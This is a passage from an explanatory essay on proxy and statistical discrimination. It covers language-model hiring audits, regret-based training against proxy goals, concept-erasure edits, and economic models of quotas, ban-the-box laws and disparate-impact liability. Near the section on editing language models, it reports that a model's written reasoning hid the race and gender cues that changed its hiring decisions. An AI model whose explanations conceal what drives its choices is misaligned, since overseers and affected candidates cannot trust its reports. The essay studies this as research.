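Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10% to generalize correctly in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, every version of regret-based training succeeded at 1%.

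The most advanced version could edit levels to create similar ones, and the researchers gave it the true best score for each level. It generalized well in all three worlds, even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Less advanced versions failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because the adversary hardly ever found one. When there were no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the edits could create them.

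Designers usually don't know the best possible score, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the agent's highest score in that level so far. In keys and chests, the version that edited levels then did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent rarely scored well by chance. Its best score was low, so its regret seemed small. This is much like a learning trap, since an agent that has never done well in a level provides no evidence that it could do better.

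Regret-based training can remove an unwanted proxy without anyone knowing whether the agent inferred from it or pursued it. The method depends only on the agent's score, so its results don't show which the agent did.

### How language models choose between job candidates

Language models are better suited to the economists' tests, because researchers can change what a model reads about a person without retraining it. In the largest such study of hiring, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates and wrote eight versions of each résumé, with every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not disabled. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different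 qualifications.

With qualifications held constant, the twenty post-trained models selected women about 13% more often than men, which means picking the woman about 53% of the time in a choice between one man and one woman. They selected Black candidates about 8% more often than white ones and disabled candidates about 6% less often than others. In earlier experiments, human employers slightly favored women but responded to Black applicants 32% less often than to white ones and to disabled applicants 41% less often than to others.

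A fixed preference for a group should shift the log odds of selection, the scale that Wang and colleagues use, by the same amount whatever else the résumé contains. But the models rewarded the same qualifications more in some groups than in others. An increase of one standard deviation in general skills raised the log odds by 0.19 for white men without a disability. The increase was larger by 0.13 for women, 0.12 for Black candidates and 0.14 for disabled candidates. Phelps's employer would behave like this if it thought that evidence of skill was more informative for these groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with human employers, however, better résumés helped applicants with Black names less than those with white names.

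The group also had a different effect when evidence was missing. Candidates with no work experience had no work section in their résumés, so the résumés didn't show their general skills either.

| Effect on the odds of selection | With work history | Without work history |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +15% | +10% |
| Black candidates compared with white ones | +10% | +8% |
| Disabled candidates compared with others | −7% | −11% |

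The changes for women and disabled candidates are statistically significant, but the change for Black candidates is not. Phelps's model predicts this pattern for an employer that expects less of a group.

This resembles statistical discrimination but doesn't fit its simplest version. If the models only predicted that women would perform worse, women without a work history should have been at a disadvantage, but they still had an advantage of 10%. If the models predicted that women would perform better, the advantage should have grown when the work history was missing, and it didn't. A preference for women combined with a prediction that they would perform worse would explain both results. Other combinations might too, since choices alone can't separate predictions from preferences.

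### What post-training changed

Ten of the post-trained models had a matching base model. In these pairs, the advantage for women grew by 396% after post-training, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

These figures exaggerate the change, because the base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Post-training also increased the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Dividing each group effect by the effect of a year's work experience gives a fairer comparison, shown below in months of experience.

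| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage for women | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Advantage for Black candidates | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Penalty for disabled candidates | 4.4 | 2.6 |

By this measure, post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates only slightly, and it reduced the disability penalty. The models relied more on group labels mainly because they relied more on everything in the résumé. But the extra penalties for missing work history were close to zero in the base models, and post-training increased them significantly for all three groups.

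Wang and colleagues searched the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully public training data, for the source of the difference between groups. Among the safety examples, texts supporting equal standing for disabled people were 34% less common than similar texts about gender and 40% less common than those about race. In the largest Olmo model, post-training shifted the signals associated with women and Black candidates toward hiring, but by the final layer it had shifted those associated with disability slightly against hiring.

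This is suggestive, but the researchers did not change the data and retrain a model to see whether the penalty disappeared. If their explanation is correct, it points more toward a taste than a belief, because texts that argue for equal treatment contain little evidence about how productive anyone is but could teach a model to favor some groups.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether the beliefs implied by these choices are accurate. The candidates were invented, so nobody can check how well they would have done the job.

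### Do other audits agree?

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) reached similar conclusions about race and gender using names instead of explicit labels. They gave 14 models pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and asked whether to call back each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Every later model they tested showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favored men. One of the newest models, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or gender, so post-training does not inevitably make a model favor women and Black candidates.

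Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for gender in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 realistic résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether it was playing a recruiter or a senior expert. Part of the gap came from wording, because the female versions described candidates in warmer terms and the male versions in more assertive ones. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three of four models playing the recruiter, but only one of four playing the senior expert.

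These results may be compatible. A model could prefer to hire women and still predict lower pay for them because women earn less in the labor market. The lower estimate could be an accurate belief about an unfair outcome. Keita and colleagues did not compare the estimates with real salaries, so they can't tell whether the estimates are accurate.

Some apparent disparities are only noise. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out a mistake in an earlier draft of their study. They had compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same model, and had treated a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so a ratio of 2.25 can appear without any bias. After correcting this, they still found a small effect in hiring, with white male names receiving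 the lowest scores.

Models may also react to less obvious signs of ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), résumés for 98 jobs differed only in the languages the candidate listed. The version with a language associated with Chinese candidates did best on average in all four models, although none of the jobs explicitly required a language. But the models may have been rewarding the language as a skill.

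Only one of the earlier audits, *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), directly tried to separate beliefs from tastes. It showed ten models between 10% and 100% of each of 300 résumés to test whether the gap between men and women changed as a model learned more about the candidate. For eight of the models, *JobFair* found no significant change and concluded that the bias was taste-based. That conclusion is uncertain because the test used a very strict significance threshold, 0.05% instead of the usual 5%, and could easily have missed moderate changes. Removing random parts of a résumé may also have left its most informative lines in place.

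### What a full test would need

*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) separately models how skilled the members of each group are, how skilled employers believe them to be, and how much employers can learn from the available evidence. A full test of a language model would need to measure all three, along with the model's choices.

Researchers could start from Bohren and colleagues' experiment with math questions. They would show the model profiles of real people who had taken the test, so the researchers would know the true scores. They would ask the model to choose between people and, in separate conversations, to predict each person's score. They would also vary the evidence by showing the model none, five or twenty of a person's answers.

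Comparing the model's predictions with the true scores would show whether its beliefs were accurate. If it still preferred one of two people when its predictions for them were equal, that preference would look like a taste. The researchers could also give the model the true group averages and see whether its choices changed.

A model's stated predictions may differ from what drives its choices. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, offer a way to check. They recorded a model's internal activity while it read statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and compared it with its activity on statements by beginners. The difference is a direction in that activity that seems to represent expertise. Pushing one small model, Gemma-2-2B, in this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 50% to 75%, and pushing it the other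 way lowered the share to 25%.

They then measured how strongly this expertise signal responded to descriptions of the person asking a question. Race and income affected the signal in some models, and the pattern varied. Race had little effect on the complexity of the models' answers, so a test of the answers alone would have missed its effect on the signal. Stating a relevant occupation usually reduced the differences in two of the three models, as one would expect if those models used group membership as evidence of expertise. In the third, it often increased them.

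None of these studies combines all the necessary measurements.

| Study | Measured beliefs | True outcomes | Varied information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | The critic's predictions | Rewards in the game | Coin visible or absent, for the critic only |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | None | None | Work history present or absent |
| *JobFair* | None | None | 10% to 100% of the résumé |
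| Fuentes and Mueller | Internal expertise signal | None | Occupation stated or omitted |

True outcomes are the hardest data to obtain for hiring. Employers observe the performance of only the people they hired, and supervisors' ratings may be biased. A math quiz avoids both problems, but a model's predictions about who is good at math may reveal little about how it would choose a nurse or an electrician.

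## Does hiding the proxy from the optimizer help?

The simplest way to try to stop a program from judging people by their group is to delete group membership from its data. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) notes that few researchers favor this approach, which they call blindness, because machine learning can effectively recreate the missing trait from the remaining data.

### A substitute takes over

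Suppose average productivity is 100 in group A and 90 in group B, and the groups are equally large. A program predicts a worker's productivity from their group and a postcode marker, which is 1 for neighborhoods where most people belong to group B and 0 elsewhere. The marker matches the worker's group 90% of the time, but within each group it is unrelated to productivity. Least-squares training therefore assigns a penalty of 10 to membership in group B and a penalty of 0 to the marker.

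If the employer deletes the group and retrains the program, the marker's coefficient changes from b to b′:

$$b'_{\text{marker}}=b_{\text{marker}}+b_{\text{group}}\cdot\delta,\qquad \delta=\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{group},\text{marker})}{\text{Var}(\text{marker})}$$

Here δ is the difference in group B's share between the two kinds of neighborhood, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The marker's coefficient goes from 0 to 0 + (−10 × 0.8) = −8, a change economists call omitted-variable bias.

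The productivity difference is still in the records after the group is deleted, so the program can still reduce its error by using the marker to predict that difference. The group difference adds 25 to the average squared error when the program has neither the group nor the marker, but only 9 when it has the marker alone.

Hiding the group reduces the average gap between the program's predictions for the two groups from 10 points to 6.4. But the 10% of group A workers who live in group B neighborhoods now get a prediction of 91 instead of 100. Adding a second marker that is as accurate as neighborhood, with independent mistakes, would widen the average gap to 7.8 points, and each further marker would bring it closer to 10.

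Real job applications contain many such markers. The 2024 study *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from applications, and a model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left, such as previous jobs or a dialect of English.

### Laws that hid criminal records

Many American cities and states have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. These "ban the box" laws usually let employers check later in hiring. The laws hide a direct signal instead of the applicant's group, and an employer with a weaker direct signal has more reason to rely on the group.

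Suppose 10% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B have a criminal record, and a record lowers an employer's estimate of an applicant by 20 points. An employer that can ask about records deducts 20 points from applicants who have one and nothing from the rest. If it can't ask, it deducts each group's average, which is 2 points for everyone in A and 6 for everyone in B. Group B applicants with a record then gain 14 points and those without one lose 6, but the group's average deduction is still 6 points.

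Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after both places banned questions about criminal records on job applications. Employers that asked about records called back applicants without a conviction 63% more often than those with one. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

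Those employers were apparently guessing, inaccurately, who had a record. If they simply averaged over applicants with and without convictions, they would have widened the gap this much only if they believed that about 65% of Black applicants and no white applicants had a conviction. Agan and Starr think employers had exaggerated impressions of real differences in conviction rates, which would make this inaccurate statistical discrimination.

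Evidence on actual employment is less consistent. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared places that adopted the laws at different times. They found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. Burton and Wasser (2024) corrected errors in the list of laws and repeated the analysis. They still found a similar effect in one national survey, but no significant effect in a much larger one.

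Craigie (2020) found that the laws helped people with convictions get public-sector jobs, and found no sign of discrimination against young minority men with little education. Rose (2021) found that Seattle's law had almost no effect on the employment of people with records, possibly because employers ran their checks later. The callback experiment is good evidence that employers substitute race for a hidden record at the first stage of hiring, but how many jobs Black men lose as a result remains uncertain.

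### What counts as using a proxy?

Economists call the group a proxy for productivity. Lawyers and computer scientists who study discrimination usually use "proxy" to mean a feature that stands in for the group, such as a postcode. They disagree about when a model is using such a proxy.

Tschantz separates several conditions that earlier definitions combine in different ways. The weakest is capacity, which means someone could infer the group from the marker. Many harmless features have it. For example, a genetic test for the variant that causes sickle cell anemia correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is relying on race.

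A stricter condition is that the marker actually changes the model's output. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require this influence along with a strong association in both directions, so that the group predicts the marker as well as the reverse. They measure the association between a marker X and a group Z as

$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

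where H measures uncertainty in bits. The result is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for an unrelated feature. In the postcode example, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain in each direction and the total is 1.47, so the association is 0.36. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, use the squared correlation instead, which is 0.64. They measure influence by how much of the variance in the predictions comes from the suspect part of the model.

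Datta and colleagues look inside the program because its results alone can be misleading. In one example, a bank offers loans to everyone in white neighborhoods, and also to people in Black neighborhoods who show little interest in borrowing. The bank can make equal numbers of offers to both races this way while still using neighborhood as a proxy for race.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, say that proxy discrimination occurs when a feature is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of its link to the group. A related test compares how much the model relies on the marker when group membership is an input and when it isn't. Suppose living in a group B neighborhood also means a long commute that lowers productivity by 3 points. The marker's penalty is then 3 points when group membership is an input and 11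 when it isn't, so 8 of the 11 points come from the marker's role as a substitute for group membership.

This comparison depends on the training method. Tschantz points out that if two features predict the outcome equally well, some methods split the weight evenly between them, and each feature then looks like a proxy for the other.

### How much does one feature reveal?

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test of capacity that looks for a feature's most revealing value or range of values. An average measure can miss a feature that reveals the group for only a few people. In one of Sharma's simulations, a feature had a special value for 1% of people, and about 92% of them belonged to the group, but the overall correlation was only 0.19.

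The test compares the group's share among people with the most revealing value to a threshold T:

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the strength of evidence the user chooses to require, expressed as a Bayes factor. This is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. A fixed threshold of 95% would treat groups unequally, because it would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

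The postcode marker is nine times more common in group B than in group A, so the verdict depends on the chosen B.

| Test | Does the postcode marker count? |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the group | Yes (0.8), even if no model uses it |
| Datta and colleagues | Only if the required association is 0.36 or less |
| Yeom and colleagues | Only if the required association is 0.64 or less |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes, because it predicts productivity only through the group |
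| Penalty with and without the group | Yes, because it rises from 0 to 8 |
| Sharma, with B = 3 | Yes, because 90% is above the threshold of 75% |
| Sharma, with B = 19 | No, because 90% is below the threshold of 95% |

(The tests of Datta and Yeom also require enough influence, which the marker has here because it is the program's only input.)

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) instead defines a proxy by cause and effect, so the marker can count as a proxy only if group membership affects where people live. The paper's remedy is to adjust the weight on the proxy to cancel any influence the proxy has through other features.

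Mathematics alone can't settle which of these tests to use. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is clearly right, and that a precise ban on proxy discrimination will either cover too little or rule out almost all classification. An employer can also defend a useful proxy by arguing that it makes predictions more accurate. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) suggests dropping a variable correlated with sex if the model is equally accurate without it. The equivalent test would keep the postcode marker, because the program's predictions get worse without it.

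Instead of removing the suspect feature, Sharma trains a second program that uses the other features to adjust it until it predicts group membership less accurately. In simulations with highly predictive features, adjusting the features that had failed the test kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that removing them would have lost, and the adjusted features passed the test. But the test examines one feature at a time. Two independent postcode markers would each pass at B = 19, although someone with both has an almost 99% probability of belonging to group B. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

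### Hiding the group only when predicting

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that stops the marker from acting as a proxy for the group and keeps more accuracy than banning every contentious variable. The employer includes the group when estimating the model, so the marker's weight reflects only what it predicts apart from the group. When making predictions, the employer then replaces each person's group with the population average.

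In the long-commute version of the example, the fitted rule is 100 − 10·group − 3·marker. Half the workers belong to group B, so the employer enters 0.5 as everyone's group, and the rule becomes 95 − 3·marker. Workers who live in the same neighborhood now get the same prediction regardless of group, and the marker's penalty reflects only the commute.

| What the employer does | Marker's penalty | Average gap between groups | Added squared error |
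|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both inputs | 3 | 12.4 | 0 |
| Deletes the group | 11 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Averages out the group | 3 | 2.4 | 25 |
| Deletes both inputs | 0 | 0 | 39.25 |

Averaging out the group reduces accuracy more than deleting it does, because a program without access to the group recovers much of the lost accuracy through the marker. Pope and Sydnor's method therefore prevents substitution but leaves the incentive for it. An employer who cares only about accuracy would still choose one of the first two rows.

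The method also requires data on each person's group, which an employer may not have or be allowed to use. It works only if the model includes the right variables. If the commute mattered differently for each group, or if the group's coefficient reflected a biased measure of productivity, the remaining penalty on the marker could be wrong.

### When a person makes the final decision

Hiding a person's group from a program can also backfire when the program only advises a decision-maker who can still see the group. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a decision-maker who overestimates the difference between two groups and updates this belief using the program's prediction.

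Suppose a manager believes that group B is 10 points less productive than group A, but the true difference is 2. A program that ignores group gives the manager the average productivity of similar workers. This can correct a mistaken belief about the overall average, but not about the difference, so the manager still judges group B 10 points lower. A program that gives a separate average for each group also helps correct the belief about the difference. Suppose individual productivity has a variance of 100, the manager's uncertainty about each group's average has a variance of 25, and the program has data on 12 workers from each group. The manager then gives the data three times as much weight as the original belief, and the believed difference falls to (10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4 points.

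| | Gap if the program decides | Gap if the manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Program ignores the group | 0 | 10 |
| Program uses the group | 2 | 4 |

Gillis and colleagues prove that this reversal holds generally when there is enough data, provided the manager hasn't ruled out the truth in advance. The manager's decisions also become more accurate, so in this setting fairness and accuracy don't conflict.

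In a test of the idea, 1,241 people guessed how well others had done on a math test. Each participant saw a test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for similar people. Participants who saw averages for men and women combined guessed on average that men had done better, although women had. This gap disappeared when the averages were separate for men and women.

The results, which Gillis and colleagues describe as preliminary, only partly support the model. When men and women had matching ages and education, participants given the combined averages rated them about equally. The gap in the main result arose because participants misunderstood how education related to scores for each gender. For the matched profiles, separate averages made guesses more accurate but widened the difference between men and women.

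### Editing the group out of a language model

A language model can infer a person's group from almost anything in a text, so deleting individual words may achieve little. Researchers have instead tried to remove the information after the model has inferred it. Traits such as gender often correspond to a direction in the model's activations (its internal activity), as expertise did in Fuentes and Mueller's experiment.

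Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, located these directions by comparing a model's average activations for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about men and women. They then changed the activations at every layer while the model judged résumés. For a single trait, the edit is

$$v'=v-\left(v\cdot u-b\right)u$$

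where v is the original activation, u is the direction for the trait, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edited activation has the same value along this direction whoever the candidate is. This closely resembles Pope and Sydnor's method, because it replaces an individual's group with an average after training is over.

Instructions not to discriminate had worked well in simple tests. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. In the models they edited, the differences usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5.

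The edit also worked when the résumés revealed race only indirectly, through membership in alumni networks of either historically Black colleges, such as Howard, or mostly white ones, such as Georgetown. Colleges differ in more than race, but the researchers had found the race direction using separate texts that stated race or signalled it through names. The edit's success therefore suggests that the models had been inferring race from the colleges.

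Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed this. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its written reasoning never mentioned either trait.

The side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit that set the direction to zero left some models unable to give valid answers. The study had no data on how well any candidate would do the job, so it can't show whether the edited models chose better or worse workers.

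Other attempts have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed about half the racial bias in two smaller models, but that their edit didn't transfer well to differently worded prompts. Removing a single direction may also miss part of what a model represents. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that thorough removal often requires neutralizing a large part of the representation, which can make it less useful for other tasks. In image generators, *EMMA* (2025) found that supposedly erased concepts often came back when a prompt described them indirectly.

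Even complete removal may discard something useful. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that a trait can be entangled with information relevant to the task, and that incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection. Karvonen and Marks edited models that had finished training, so the models could not adapt to the edit. Omitted-variable reasoning suggests that if a company trained an edited model further on records in which race predicted the outcome, training could give more weight to whatever traces of race remained.

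### When hiding works

Hiding the group works if nothing left in the data can replace it. In the original postcode example, a marker that matched the group 60% of the time would get a penalty of 2 instead of 8, and the average gap between the groups' predictions would be 0.4 points. A marker that matched the group half the time would get no penalty.

*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar case. The researchers trained programs to score short biographies, using example scores that were biased by gender. The programs reproduced the bias until the researchers removed gendered words from the biographies. After that, the programs treated men and women almost equally and became better at finding suitable candidates. Gender had helped them predict the biased scores but not the candidates' suitability, so hiding it brought their predictions closer to the target.

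Hiding can also work when the unequal treatment was a matter of taste. An employer who dislikes group B doesn't need to know an applicant's group to judge their productivity, so hiding it doesn't make the firm's judgments less accurate or give it a financial reason to look for a substitute. But a determined employer could still find one. If working with someone from group B bothered the employer as much as losing 10 points of productivity, the employer would deduct 8 points for the postcode marker, by the same arithmetic as before. A program trained only on accurate productivity records would not learn a penalty based on distaste.

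The effect of hiding the proxy from a trained agent depends on whether the designers hide it before or after the agent learns to pursue it. If they remove all color from the training mazes, the agent can't learn to pursue red things, although it may learn to pursue something else the training doors share, such as their position. If they hide color only after the agent has learned to pursue red things, the agent can no longer find them, but hiding color doesn't give it the goal of reaching doors.

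## What changes the incentive to rely on a proxy?

An employer relies on a proxy because it makes decisions more profitable, and deleting the proxy from the data does not remove that incentive. The incentive can weaken if the employer gets better information about each applicant, faces different payoffs, or must follow a rule about how it acts on its beliefs. The corresponding changes in a trained system are to its inputs, its training score, and the step that turns its predictions into actions.

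### Better information about each applicant

Phelps's employer relies less on the group as the test improves. In the earlier example, group A averages 100, group B averages 90, and the firm hires anyone it estimates at 100 or more. If a new test cuts the noise variance from 100 to 25, the firm still hires half of group A, but the share of group B it hires rises from 8% to 13%.

*Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) examines a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a job test. Testing had no measurable effect on minority hiring, even though minority applicants scored significantly lower. Many people fear that tests will reduce minority hiring because minority applicants often score lower on standardized tests. Testing also raised the median time that new workers stayed in the job by about 10%.

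Phelps's formula explains how both can be true. If managers already assumed that group B averaged 90, their estimates for its members average 90 both before and after the test. They learn nothing new about the group from its low scores, and the test only helps them pick better individuals within it. If managers had instead assumed that everyone averaged 95, the test would have lowered their estimates for group B by 5 points on average. Autor and Scarborough conclude that the managers had, in effect, already been discriminating statistically. The evidence is indirect because it rests on the absence of a change. It also doesn't confirm that better tests raise minority hiring, as they do in the example.

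Firms may also invest too little in judging applicants from the group they mostly reject. In the example, the better test raises the firm's average gain by 0.75 points per group A applicant but by only 0.34 points per group B applicant, because few group B applicants come close to the bar.

A trained program doesn't adjust to a better signal by itself. The least-squares program from earlier learned the rule 50 + 0.5·score − 5·group from the old test. If the firm installs the new test without retraining the program, it keeps deducting 5 points from group B, and its average squared error falls from 50 to 31. Retraining would change the rule to 20 + 0.8·score − 2·group and cut the error further, to 20. But retraining wouldn't change an agent whose goal is the proxy itself, unless the new training data included cases where the proxy and the target differ.

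### Requiring equal results

A quota changes payoffs by making it costly, or illegal, to select too few people from a group. Coate and Loury's model shows that a quota may not change what employers believe. In the earlier example, 60% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified for a demanding task, and employers give it to 64.8% of A and 10.4% of B. Workers who get the task earn a premium of 1. Becoming qualified costs 0.1 for a fifth of workers, 0.4 for another two fifths and 0.9 for the rest.

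Suppose the government requires employers to give the task to 64.8% of group B as well. If group B is very small, employers will leave group A's threshold at 0.4 and lower group B's threshold t until enough people pass:

$$0.2\,(1-t^2)+0.8\,(1-t)^2=0.648,\qquad t\approx 0.24$$

The first term counts qualified workers who pass, and the second counts unqualified workers who pass. The quota has raised the benefit of becoming qualified, 2t(1 − t), from 0.32 to about 0.37, but the next group of workers would need 0.4 to become qualified. The same 20% therefore become qualified, and employers' low opinion of group B remains correct. About 71% of the group B workers on the demanding task are unqualified. Employers used to gain 0.04 per group B worker and now lose 0.27.

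A good outcome is also possible under the same quota. If employers believed that 60% of group B was qualified, they would treat it as they treat group A. This would meet the quota at no cost and make the belief come true. The outcome would then persist even if the government lifted the quota.

The outcome depends on employers' initial beliefs. To reach the better outcome under the quota, employers must start out believing that at least 31% of group B is qualified, slightly more than the 28% needed without it. A temporary training subsidy could raise those beliefs by getting more workers qualified. With the quota, paying 0.04 to each worker whose cost is 0.4 would be enough, compared with 0.08 without it. Once 60% are qualified and employers have noticed, the benefit exceeds the full cost and the subsidy can end.

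A lower target would also work, because group B's incentive is strongest when the threshold is neither very high nor very low.

| Required share of group B on the task | Threshold | Benefit of becoming qualified | Share who become qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement (10.4%) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 52% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 64.8% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 20% |

In this example, any minimum between about 16% and 60% would lead 60% of the group to become qualified. Employers would then voluntarily choose a share of 64.8%. Fang and Moro describe a related result from another 1993 paper by Coate and Loury, whose model also includes some prejudiced employers. In that model, gradually rising targets are more likely to end the disparity than a demand for immediate proportional representation.

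The size of the group matters too. If the two groups were equally large, an employer required to select them at equal rates would save money by raising group A's threshold as well. The thresholds would be about 0.71 for A and 0.52 for B, and 60% of both groups would find it worthwhile to become qualified. In this example, the bad outcome persists under an equal-rates rule only if the minority group makes up less than about a tenth of workers.

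### How a quota can reduce skills

The quota in the example above does not help. Coate and Loury also constructed a case where a quota can do harm. The version here follows Fang and Moro's account, with numbers added.

Suppose a test result can be pass, fail or unclear. Qualified workers pass 40% of the time, unqualified workers fail 70% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Workers' costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share who become qualified equals the benefit of being qualified.

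Employers accept unclear results from group A. A qualified worker from A is then certain to get the better task, and an unqualified one has a 30% chance. Qualifying therefore raises a worker's chance by 70 percentage points, and 70% become qualified. Employers reject unclear results from group B. A qualified worker from B has a 40% chance and an unqualified one has none, so 40% become qualified. Both policies are profitable if an employer loses twice as much from an unqualified worker on the task as it gains from a qualified one.

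Group A's share on the task is 79%. If group B is a tenth of the workforce, the most profitable way to match that share is to accept everyone from B with an unclear result and half of those who fail. An unqualified worker from B then gets the task 65% of the time, so the benefit of training falls to 0.35. Fewer people in B train, and employers have to accept more failing applicants to keep meeting the quota. This continues until employers accept 57% of failing applicants and 30% of group B is qualified, down from 40%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium.

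Wages in these examples don't respond to the policy, but Moro and Norman studied a quota in a market where firms compete for workers by raising pay. Fang and Moro explain that among workers on the simple task, those in group B then earn less than they produce, while those in group A earn more than they produce. The quota may therefore reduce the average earnings of group B, which it was meant to help, although it can also improve that group's incentive to train.

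These results show that equal selection rates are weak evidence that employers have stopped relying on a group stereotype. It doesn't follow that quotas usually fail, because the failures depend on particular costs and test results, and the same models also have good outcomes.

### Making unequal results expensive

Legal liability can work like a charge on unequal results. Suppose employers in the first quota example pay a charge for each additional group B worker they would need to assign to the demanding task to match group A's share. An employer will lower group B's threshold as long as accepting the next worker avoids a charge larger than the expected loss from that worker.

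A charge of 0.5, measured in units of what an employer gains from one qualified worker on the task, lowers group B's threshold from 0.8 to 0.57. The benefit of becoming qualified rises to 0.49, and 60% of the group become qualified. The gap then disappears, so employers pay nothing. A charge of 0.1 is too small to change who becomes qualified. A charge of 1 makes employers close the gap at once by lowering the threshold to 0.24, as under the quota, so only 20% become qualified. Any charge between about 0.21 and 0.83 would work.

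Laws against disparate impact impose something like this charge. They cover practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group, such as the postcode rule in the earlier example. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required diplomas and test scores without showing that they related to the work. Congress wrote the principle into employment law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Once workers show that a practice harms their group more than others, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, workers can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, which gives employers a reason to look for better direct signals.

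An employer's expected cost also depends on how likely a claim is. In April 2025, a US executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal the 1991 statute or workers' right to sue under it, but it made a federal case less likely. European Union directives prohibit the same kind of practice, which they call indirect discrimination, unless the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

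Liability differs from the charge in the example because an employer can defend a practice that has a business justification. This defence protects the use of useful direct signals, but it may also protect the use of a feature that predicts productivity only because of a self-fulfilling belief, since the employer's records would show a real correlation.

The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a penalty in the training score for unequal selection rates. It has the same weakness as the quota, because a program can equalize the rates by accepting people from one group almost regardless of the evidence. Likewise, the bonus for variety in the hiring game with invented groups changed the models' rewards, but there was little sign that it changed their predictions about each group.

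### Requiring one standard for everyone

In Coate and Loury's model, the government can see how many people employers select but not what they believe. *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2025) considers what a regulator can do when a program forms those beliefs and the regulator can inspect them.

The program estimates f(i, x), the probability that a person from group i with other features x is qualified. The employer can use these estimates, but only after averaging them over the groups:

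$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha_A\,f(A,x)+\alpha_B\,f(B,x)$$

The weights are fixed and add up to 1. Everyone with the same features gets the same score, regardless of group, and the employer must accept everyone whose score reaches a single cutoff. Zhu calls this rule "common identity". Pope and Sydnor's method of averaging out the group is one version of it. In another version, one group's weight is 1 and the other's is 0, so the employer judges everyone as if they belonged to the first group.

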